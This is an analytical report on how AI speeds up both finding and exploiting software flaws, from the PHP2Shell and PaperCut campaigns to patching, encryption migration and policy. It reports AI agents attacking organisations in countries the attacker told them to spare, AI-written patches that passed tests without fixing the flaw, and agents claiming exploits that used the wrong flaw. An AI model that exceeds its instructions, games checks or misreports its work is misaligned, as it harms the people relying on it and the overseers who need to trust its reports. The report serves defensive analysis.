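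*Agents Gone Wild*, an analysis of the campaign by the security company GreyNoise, reports at least 440 compromised servers in 48 countries. The attacker had told the agents to spare 28 countries, including Russia and China, but the agents attacked some organisations there anyway. A person still had to decide what to do with the access. Clubic's *Assisté par des centaines d’agents IA* reports that nothing further happened at several victims for days because the attacker gave no new orders.

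The PHP flaws had existed for more than a decade. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that researchers had noticed some of the underlying problems in 2024 but considered them too complicated to exploit. By early August 2026, the security company Calif had working exploits, using frontier models and its own experts. OpenAI and the security company Wiz later found the flaws independently, another sign that people with similar models find the same flaws.

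Attackers knew about the flaws in PHP before the patches were released. The timeline in Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* starts with an attempt to exploit them that Amazon recorded on a decoy server on 17 October. Amazon doesn't know how the attackers learned of the flaws, according to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk*. Details leaked on 20 October, so PHP's developers released the patches a day early. Cloudflare, which protects websites, saw tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes after the announcement and millions by the next day.

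Very few of these attempts seem to have worked at first. Amazon called the flaws "broadly exploited" on the day of the patch, but three days later the PHP Foundation knew of no successful attack. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reports that the first confirmed success was against a researcher's decoy. Old systems will remain in danger much longer. IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* cites a scan that found about 884,000 machines on the internet running PHP 8.1 or older, versions that no longer get regular updates. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes a forensics expert who expects that many devices with PHP built in will never get a patch.

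On his monthly schedule, Tarnbrook's IT manager would have patched PaperCut on 7 September, a week after the PaperCut agents' first break-in, and PHP on 2 November, at least a week after the first confirmed PHP attack. Both patches happened to come out late in the month. Had they come out earlier in the month, he could have taken more than twice as long to install them.

### Is the time to exploit still falling?

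The median had already dropped to about five days by 2023. The most useful yearly comparison since then is VulnCheck's, quoted on longform.social. In 2025, attackers exploited nearly a third of the 884 flaws in its data on or before the day of disclosure, up from about a quarter in 2024. That share measures how often attackers act before the public warning, but not how fast they turn a patch into an exploit. The data also end before the strongest current models appeared.

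Google says in a white paper promoting automated defence that the average time to exploit is "plummeting". According to a Thai news summary on HeadTopics, a Google Cloud executive says it fell from about 1.3 years to 1.6 days. An average like this can mislead, because a flaw published in October 2026 can't show a delay of more than about two months by early December. Exploits that take a year aren't in the data yet, so recent flaws seem to be exploited faster than old ones.

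Mosk avoids the problem by observing every flaw for the same period, such as 90 days, but this leaves too few cases. Only five Glasswing flaws published after the launch had their first known attack in the 90 days after disclosure. He concludes that nobody can yet estimate from them whether attackers have become faster. Fast attacks also happened without the newest models. In late 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in a widely used web framework within days of its disclosure, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026).

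### Counting flaws and counting harm

Disclosure records show how many flaws people have found and published, and attack catalogues show how many of those flaws attackers have exploited, but neither measures harm. The two PaperCut flaws would add two to the count of exploited flaws whether attackers broke into one organisation or 395. The theft of $6.3 billion from Binance might add nothing to it, because the published account describes fake job interviews and stolen credentials rather than a new software flaw.

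Harm can therefore grow while the number of exploited flaws stays the same, if agents use each flaw against more victims. A flaw can also cause harm when hardly anyone manages to exploit it. For example, Britain took 32 government services offline after the PHP announcement, largely as a precaution while staff installed the updates.

GreyNoise's figures for PaperCut come closer to measuring harm because they count victims. The attacker collected passwords or other credentials from 280 victims and gained full administrative control of the network at only 12, or 3 per cent of all victims. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker planned to steal data, install ransomware or sell the access.

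## What would it take to harden systems faster than they are attacked?

Researchers began auditing PHP with AI on 30 July 2026, and the patch for the flaws they found came out 83 days later. Two weeks after that, about half of the websites in a large study still showed no sign of the patch. Finding the flaws was quicker than checking the reports, writing and releasing a fix, and getting it onto millions of servers. AI has helped least with getting fixes onto servers.

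### From discovery to patch

The security company Calif reported the first PHP flaw. Most of the dates used for this table come from Calif's timeline, which OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década* (2026) summarises.

| Stage | Time for the PHP flaws | Main cause of the delay | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | 12 days from the start of the audit to the first report | Nobody had searched with capable models before | Paid AI searches of neglected software |
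| Checking | 4 days | A report may be wrong | A working demonstration with every report |
| Writing the fix | 67 days | The change affected PHP's core and other people's extensions | More paid developers, AI drafts and tests |
| Releasing | One day earlier than planned, after a leak | Many companies have to release together | Fewer people in the secret, firewall rules prepared in advance |
| Installing | Two days for most sites on managed hosting, over four weeks for many others | Each owner has to act | Automatic updates, or someone else doing the work |

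The 12 days do not include the two years in which PHP's developers already knew about the underlying problem. If PHP ran out of memory during a request, it could leave data half-finished and later treat it as complete. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains that the team did not consider the problem urgent at first and changed its mind several times about how to fix it without breaking extensions.

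AI made a longstanding flaw in PHP urgent by showing how to exploit it. A researcher at the security company Wiz asked an AI agent whether a weakness in the website software WordPress also affected its rival Drupal. Eight hours later, the agent reported that it didn't, but that there was a problem in PHP itself. The researcher assumed the model had made a mistake. Wiz's specialists then spent several days working out how the flaw behaved and reproducing it, according to UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*.

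OpenAI has since run this kind of search on a much larger scale. In October 2026, its agents picked out the 7 per cent of the Linux kernel that seemed most worth attacking and found 2,308 possible flaws there within 12 hours. Other agents reproduced 1,724 of them in 30 hours. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that the agents ended up with 948 separate flaws that would each give an ordinary user full control of the machine, and a patch for each. The run cost about $1.2 million, or $1,280 per flaw. Hacking contests have paid $20,000 or more for a single exploit of this type.

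Ten days after the start, Linux's developers had accepted patches for 61 of the 948 flaws, or 6 per cent. Another 43 had patches waiting, and 299 were being reported and discussed in public, where attackers can also read about them.

### Who checks the reports?

Volunteers maintain much of the most widely used software, and AI has made it easy to send them plausible reports of flaws that don't exist. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the free data-transfer program cURL, stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports in early 2026 because fewer than 5 per cent of the AI-generated ones were valid, according to AI Beat's *Something happened a month ago, and the world switched* (2026).

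If a volunteer needs half an hour to check a report and 5 per cent of reports are valid, finding each real flaw takes ten hours. If 75 per cent are valid, about the share of candidates that OpenAI's agents could reproduce in Linux, it takes 40 minutes.

Reports have improved since Stenberg's decision. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of Linux's leading developers, said in The Register's *Linux kernel czar says AI bug reports aren't slop anymore* (2026) that the "AI slop" of earlier months had given way to real reports around the end of February. But real reports take even longer to deal with, because somebody has to fix the flaw. Linux's security mailing list became "unmanageable" during the year, and Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel* notes that the developers are dropping support for some old hardware because it attracts many reports and has hardly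 any users. Removing code takes little work compared with repairing it, but the few people who still own the hardware lose support.

The most effective remedy is to have whoever runs the search check the findings. In Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme for open-source software, engineers from the security company Trail of Bits reproduce each finding, remove duplicates and reassess its severity before a maintainer sees it. OpenAI acknowledges in *Patch the Planet* that frontier models still produce many false positives. The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports PHP, has a security engineer who turns AI findings into small test cases for each project's maintainers to judge (PHP Foundation, *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering*, 2026).

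Part of the checking can be automated. Google's Mandiant unit has several agents argue over each suspected flaw, and another agent then decides whether to confirm it. Its consultants still reproduce every confirmed finding by hand, according to Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026). OpenAI's experience with Linux shows why human review is useful. In an early run, its agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 had used a different flaw from the one the agent was assigned, so patching the assigned flaw would not have stopped them.

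### Can AI write the fix?

DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help. Mayoral-Vilches reports that the systems searched 54 million lines of code and found 86 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted, plus 18 real ones that nobody had known about, at about $152 per task. That was a good price, but scores on planted flaws are a limited guide to real repair work, because maintainers also care whether the repaired program still does everything else it did before.

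Google's CodeMender, an AI security agent, writes an exploit to confirm that a flaw is real, drafts a patch, and has a second model look for anything the patch might break. A person must approve each change before it goes into a project, according to Help Net Security's *Google gives developers an AI bug hunter that also writes patches* (2026). Open-source projects accepted 72 of its fixes during the research phase, before Google began offering it to customers in July 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*).

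By June 2026, OpenAI's Codex Security tool had scanned 30,000 codebases, and the company counted more than 500,000 findings as fixed, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026). But software made that count automatically, and the findings may include many trivial ones. A maintainer had to accept each of Google's 72 fixes, so they are better evidence that AI can write acceptable repairs.

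There is also good evidence that AI-written patches often fail. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 try to repair six serious, complicated flaws under various conditions. A patch counted as a success only if it closed every known route to the flaw and left the program's other behaviour unchanged. Few patches did both. Some blocked one route but left others open, and some added a check that passed the tests but didn't fix the cause. The researchers concluded that highly automated repair was more likely to do damage or hide a flaw than to fix it.

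The six flaws were a small and deliberately hard sample, and stronger models have appeared since. In an easier trial, Kroah-Hartman generated 60 patches with what he called a "really stupid prompt", and about two thirds were correct. Those patches are useful to an expert who can spot the 20 or so incorrect ones, but they would be dangerous at Tarnbrook Freight, where nobody could tell which were wrong.

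AI repair works best where such experts are available. In November, Linus Torvalds passed on a report that one part of the Linux kernel was receiving more AI-written fixes than AI-written bug reports (Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026)). He thought most other parts hadn't got that far. Reviewing the fixes is becoming a bottleneck. Developers submitted 19,671 changes in the main intake period for Linux 7.4, compared with 13,000 or 14,000 for a typical earlier version, according to Phoronix's *The Linux 7.4 Merge Window Is Easily The Largest In Kernel History*.

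The PHP fix required more than a quick AI patch. About 15 people, most of them from competing companies, worked on it almost daily for several weeks.

### Keeping the secret until release

When many companies distribute a fix, they all have to release it at once, so many people have to keep it secret until then. The PHP leak began on 20 October, when the flaws' identification numbers got out. That evening Calif published a video of its exploit by mistake, and the next morning another company, Chainguard, released repaired software more than six hours early. *PHP2Shell*, from the web-traffic filtering company Fastly, reports that tools named after the flaws were scanning Fastly's customers about ten hours before the official patch.

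A longer period of secrecy gives developers time to write a better fix, but it also gives people more time to accidentally reveal the flaw. PHP's defenders partly made up for the leak with firewall rules, which block suspicious requests before they reach the vulnerable program. Cloudflare had its rules running about nine hours before the announcement, even for non-paying customers, according to The Vanguard USA. Website owners don't have to do anything for such rules to work, but the rules can miss a new version of the attack and protect only sites whose traffic passes through the filter.

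### Installation

The company IPinfo checked 87,865 live websites every day for two weeks after the PHP patch. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* compares sites whose hosting company updates PHP for them with sites on rented cloud servers, whose owners have to do it themselves.

| | Patched after two days | Patched after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
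| Managed hosting | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| Cloud servers run by their owners | 12.5% | 22.7% |

These are minimum figures, since some systems install a fix without changing the version number that IPinfo reads. IPinfo thinks this can't explain most of the gap, and the second row supports that view. Two thirds of the cloud sites were already at least four versions behind before the flaws became public, and fewer than one in five of those had the fix after two weeks. Most of their owners had probably stopped maintaining the server, rather than holding back the patch to test it.

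Sites on old versions of PHP were even less likely to be patched. Of 265,141 sites running versions that no longer got normal releases, 2.8 per cent moved to a repaired version within two weeks. Upgrading from such a version can mean rewriting parts of the website. According to Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026), more than half of the affected servers were still vulnerable four weeks after the patch, and PHP was about to release more critical fixes.

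IPinfo also looked at what does make owners act. When Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting certain security certificates on 27 October, the share of American university addresses using them fell from 88 to 9 per cent in a week. After attackers tampered with refrigeration systems in hundreds of French supermarkets, owners took about 90 per cent of the exposed control panels offline within a month, though they didn't repair them. But when patches came out for serious flaws in Java and Ruby in November, the number of exposed servers fell by 4 per cent or less in two weeks. (IPinfo could not see how many of those had installed the patch.)

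Automatic updates and managed hosting are therefore likely to help far more than another warning. In the race model, if Tarnbrook installed updates in two days instead of 37, the chance of an exploit arriving first would fall from 90 to 33 per cent. But Tarnbrook would have to trust somebody else's testing, and would receive a malicious update as quickly as a good one.

A patch also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. When attackers were exploiting two zero-days in Citrix's NetScaler devices in September, Mandiant's Charles Carmakal advised customers to look for signs of a break-in before updating, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

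### What hurried patching costs

In mid-November 2026, large computer systems in the United States failed on four consecutive weekdays. Microsoft's email went down on Thursday, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights nationwide for four and a half hours on Friday. JPMorgan Chase had trouble the following Monday, as did Apple and the NSA on Tuesday. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA's outage to patches for the AI-discovered PHP flaws. He said some systems did not come back as expected after their upgrades, and neither did some of their backup systems (Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026)).

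Only the NSA outage had been publicly tied to AI, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026). Anne Neuberger suggested that large organisations were probably breaking things as they rushed to fix flaws AI had found, which fits the NSA outage. But the FAA blamed a flood of data from routers, JPMorgan a software bug, and Microsoft a network upgrade unrelated to AI. Clayton told Congress that there was no indication that the events were connected, according to Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures*. The NSA outage shows that a security patch can shut down an important network, but one case can't show how often that happens.

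A rough calculation with invented figures shows when it is worth testing a patch before installing it. Suppose an untested patch has a 2 per cent chance of stopping Tarnbrook's bookings for a day, which would cost $20,000, and three days of testing would cut that chance to 0.5 per cent. Testing would save $300 on average. If a break-in would cost $200,000, testing is worthwhile only if the delay raises the chance of a break-in by less than 0.15 percentage points.

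Three more days probably add less than that for a flaw that nobody is exploiting. The decision was harder for PHP in late October, because attackers made millions of attempts but hardly any succeeded at first. A hospital would also give more weight to an outage than Tarnbrook does.

The best solution is to make a bad patch easy to undo. If Tarnbrook could go back to the old version within an hour, a failure would cost about $800 instead of $20,000, and it could install almost every patch immediately. Large organisations usually update a few machines first, then the rest if those keep working. Both methods depend on backups and spare systems that work when needed, and some of those at the NSA evidently didn't work.

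### Measures that don't depend on winning each race

Even a company that installs every patch the day it is released is exposed to zero-days. Other measures remove whole classes of flaws or limit what an intruder can do with a flaw.

| Measure | What it stops or hinders | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Exploits that corrupt a program's memory, as in PHP | Missing permission checks, stolen passwords |
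| Formal proof | Any attack that needs the proved code to break its specification | Flaws in the specification or in other code |
| Strong authentication | Guessed, reused and phished passwords | Malware on a computer where the user has logged in, stolen tokens |
| Network separation | Direct attacks on hidden systems, spread from the first machine | Misuse of connections that have to stay open |
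| Automated detection | Mass scanning, password guessing, clumsy agents | Patient and quiet intruders |

**Memory-safe languages.** In older languages such as C, which PHP's engine uses, the programmer must track which parts of memory are in use. A mistake can let an attacker read secrets or run code. Languages such as Rust check for most of these mistakes before the program runs. Linux's developers have made Rust a permanent part of the kernel, according to LWN.net's *Leading items*, but most of the kernel's roughly 40 million lines are still in C.

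Rewriting a big program used to take years, so few organisations tried. In 2026 Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. His account, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), describes one engineer supervising Claude as it converted about 535,000 lines. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, describes how GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in Rust in about three and a half months. The new version has more than 800,000 lines, and the AI bill was about $120,000.

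GitHub's bill works out at 15 cents a line. At that price, rewriting the whole Linux kernel would cost about $6 million in AI use, five times what OpenAI paid for one search for flaws in it. The true cost would be far higher, because somebody would have to test the new kernel with thousands of devices, and experts would have to review the code. A rewrite can also introduce logical mistakes that Rust doesn't catch, such as a forgotten permission check. Rewriting makes most sense for small components that handle data from strangers.

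**Formal proof.** A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. Another program can check the proof. Researchers completed one for seL4, an operating-system kernel, in 2009, but it took years of specialist work for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. AI models that can now solve hard mathematical problems should greatly reduce the work a proof takes.

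Someone still has to write a correct specification of what the program must never do. That is feasible for code that encrypts messages or signs payments. The specification for Tarnbrook's booking site, with its changing prices and special cases, would be nearly as complicated as the program itself. Proving Binance's signing software correct might not have prevented the theft there either, because the attackers used stolen credentials to reach the software.

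**Strong authentication.** A physical security key, or a passkey stored on a phone, replaces the password with a cryptographic exchange that works only with the real website, so a fake login page captures nothing an attacker can reuse. The CAIRN agents that tried 30,000 username and password combinations would have had no passwords to guess. Since most known intrusions with AI began with a password, an old flaw or an exposed service, strong authentication is probably the best purchase a small company can make. It helps less against an attacker who controls a computer after its owner has logged in, as happened at Binance. Programs can't press a button on a security key, so a company should give them tokens that expire within hours. The master key that led to the second LiteLLM attack stayed valid for months.

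**Network separation.** Three weeks after the PHP patch, most of the few confirmed break-ins had come through Palo Alto firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet, according to the consultant Daniel Card in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Closing those pages to outsiders takes minutes and would have protected the firewalls before a patch existed. Administrators then have the small inconvenience of connecting through a protected route instead.

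Separation also works within a single machine. In one campaign, attackers combined the PHP flaw with a Linux flaw to take full control of 25 servers. OpenAI's researchers advise assuming that a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary account on an out-of-date system has full control of it. They recommend isolation tools such as gVisor and Firecracker, which keep a hijacked program away from the kernel it shares with others. These tools slow programs somewhat and take expertise to set up.

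Separation alone probably won't stop the best models, as GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy suggest, but it gives defenders more time to notice them.

**Automated detection.** Many AI-run attacks are still easy to detect. Fastly stored about 250,000 requests from tools whose names included the PHP flaw's nickname, and about a third of that traffic carried a label describing it as defensive. A filter can block the rest by name, but an attacker can quickly change the name. The exploit contains no fixed text to search for, so defenders have to look for behaviour, such as a web server starting another program.

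The response has to be automatic too. The agents that attacked PaperCut broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, and no person can disconnect a server that quickly. Mayoral-Vilches tested an AI defender on a humanoid robot and a robotic lawn mower, and it contained attacks that completely took over the same machines when they were undefended. However, he works for a company that develops such defenders, and the two robots are very different from an office network. An AI defender could also disconnect the wrong machines, so Tarnbrook might let it isolate a clerk's laptop but not the booking server.

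### Encryption, the slow case

Most fixes replace one program, but replacing encryption takes years because it is built into browsers, bank cards, satellites and the chips that check whether a device's software is genuine. Governments have already started switching to replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, because a large enough quantum computer could break the public-key methods that let two computers agree on a secret key over an open network.

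On 2 December 2026, the NSA warned about AI companies' undisclosed discoveries and told everyone who runs or supplies American national security systems to speed up the change. The same day, it and two other agencies said in a joint statement that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* quotes Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, who thinks the two statements address different questions. Today's encryption still works, but spies are recording encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later.

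This gives a simple test. If data must stay secret for *x* years, the change to new encryption takes *y* years, and someone will be able to break the old encryption in *z* years, then some secrets will leak if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose an agency's files must stay secret for ten years and switching to new encryption takes four. A file a spy records just before the switch must stay secret until 14 years from now. So the agency has to act now, even if it thinks nobody will break its current encryption for a decade. Tarnbrook can wait for its suppliers, because its delivery times are worthless after a week.

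AI has also raised questions about the replacements. On 30 November, Anthropic said that an unreleased Claude model had found a new approach to the mathematics behind two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The approach needs a quantum computer and doesn't break either standard in practice. Experts quoted in The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* say it is still very far from doing so, and warn that anyone who stops moving to the new standards would be left with older methods that a quantum computer could break much more easily. Some recommend combining two kinds of encryption, so that an attacker has to break both.

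The NSA wants systems to have enough memory and processing power to switch cryptographic methods again. This flexibility costs money now, but less than buying new hardware later. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains that some devices check software using a method that is permanently built in, so the only fix is to replace them.

From 1 January 2027, new purchases for American national security systems must use post-quantum cryptography, and an order in 2026 moved the deadline for the whole federal government from 2035 to 2030. Elsewhere, as with PHP, progress depends mainly on who has to do the work. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports Cloudflare's figure that 73 per cent of the human traffic reaching its network already uses post-quantum encryption. The share is that high because a few browser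 makers and network companies could switch it on for everyone. One survey cited by ITPro found only 27 per cent of companies on course to make the change in good time.

### What governments ask for

The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries warned on 22 June 2026 that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". They urged governments and businesses to act in advance and to prepare to withstand attacks as well as prevent them (Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026)). Such a warning may help a security manager get a budget, but IPinfo's results suggest that it won't get the owner of a forgotten server to act.

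During the PHP emergency, Britain's NCSC gave much more specific advice, which was to take systems offline if they couldn't be patched. This works against any exploit, but taking an important service offline does the same harm as an attack that disables it. A few weeks later, some experts thought the danger had been overstated because real attacks proved difficult, but the NCSC couldn't have known that on 21 October. Its advice was reasonable for a council's events page but much harder to justify for a service that people need every day.

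The United States sets deadlines for federal agencies to deal with flaws that attackers are exploiting. CISA added the PHP flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 26 October and set a deadline of 29 October, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). The university certificates suggest that a deadline with consequences can work very well. But three days leave little time for testing, the order does not bind private companies, and CISA set the deadline only after it had evidence of attacks.

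The European Union makes manufacturers responsible for securing their products. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, such as routers and software. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, with reports due on a schedule of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days. From 11 December 2027, they will also have to assess risks, list the components in each product, and repair flaws without delay for as long as they have promised support. Where it suits the product, security updates must install automatically unless the user opts out, which may be the law's most useful requirement for small firms.

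Mayoral-Vilches argues that AI has already made the act outdated. A maker has to show that a product has no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, and repeats the assessment only after a substantial change. An AI agent may find a serious flaw a week later in a product that hasn't changed. He is right that the certificate is weak evidence of a product's security a year later. But the maker must keep finding and repairing flaws throughout the support period, so the law doesn't depend on the certificate alone. The larger gap is that the law can require the maker of Tarnbrook's booking software to issue a patch, but can't require Tarnbrook to install it if automatic updates are off.

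### Who would pay?

The PHP Foundation uses donations and grants to pay one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. Its director, Elizabeth Barron, told Reuters that the project receives nearly twice as many proposed changes as it did a year ago, but it doesn't have twice as many contributors (The Straits Times, *PHP Foundation 'under-funded' with only 1 full-time staff member, director says*). Companies that earn billions from free software have an interest in paying for its upkeep, but each can hope that the others will. AI companies now supply some of the money and models. This helps, but it leaves maintainers dependent on firms whose products create much of the extra work.

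Small organisations can save money by sharing the cost of keeping servers up to date. Suppose a technician at $75 an hour needs two hours a month to maintain one company's server, or $1,800 a year. A hosting company that spends 200 hours a month on 10,000 nearly identical servers, at the same hourly rate, pays $18 a year for each. The company would pay the host more than that, because the host wants a profit, but still far less than it would spend doing the work properly itself. It would also give up some control, and one mistake by the host could take down all 10,000 customers' servers.

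Old equipment is harder to secure. Commercial suppliers sell patched versions of PHP as old as 5.5, which helps companies that can't afford to rewrite their websites this year. But many network devices contain PHP that only their makers can update, and some of those makers have lost interest or gone out of business. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, warned in 2025 that much of today's technology is unsupported or has nobody to patch it (SC Media's *AI identifying weakness is only part of challenge*). If a device can't be patched, its owner has to replace it or put some protection in front of it.

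Neuberger would start with water, power and hospitals, and have AI companies help build defences around the systems there that can't be patched (Townhall's *Former National Security Official Offers Interesting Reason for Wave of Outages* (2026)). There is a good case for spending public money on this, since patients and residents suffer most from an attack and have no say in the IT budget. The American government has instead been shrinking CISA, its cybersecurity agency, which has lost over 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration. In the spring the administration proposed cutting the agency's programmes by $700 million, and Congress has yet to decide.

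### Does restricting models get in the way of repair?

*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an essay from the Stimson Center, an American think tank, argues that governments and AI companies put too much effort into keeping powerful models away from attackers and too little into patching and resilience. It argues that restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and agencies, and work only briefly because other developers catch up. The essay concedes that temporarily restricting Mythos, the first model of its kind, may have been right.

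The usual reply is that a temporary limit makes the repairs possible. OpenAI calls the period before attackers get comparable models the "Defender's Window". Happe and colleagues' finding that AI has sharply reduced the skill an attacker needs strengthens this argument. The limits and the repairs also probably don't compete for the same money, because Anthropic pays for its own filters and nothing suggests that the proposed cuts at CISA were meant to fund controls on models.

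PHP is a poor example of the window at work, though OpenAI presents it as one (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026)). Calif's Ryan Austin, who found the first flaw, says he used no special models and only tools that others could get, so an attacker could have made the same discovery in August. Someone tried to exploit the flaws four days before the patch.

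The case shows how much time defenders need. If attackers had been four months behind, the short end of AISI's estimate for open-weight models, the 83 days of finding and fixing would have left about 39 days for installation. A seven-month lag would have left about 130 days. Managed hosts needed two days to install the patch. On the cloud servers, more than half of the owners who updated within two weeks did so in the first two days, and progress then slowed. Most of the remaining owners would probably have missed either deadline, so having someone install the patch for them would help much more than a longer restriction.
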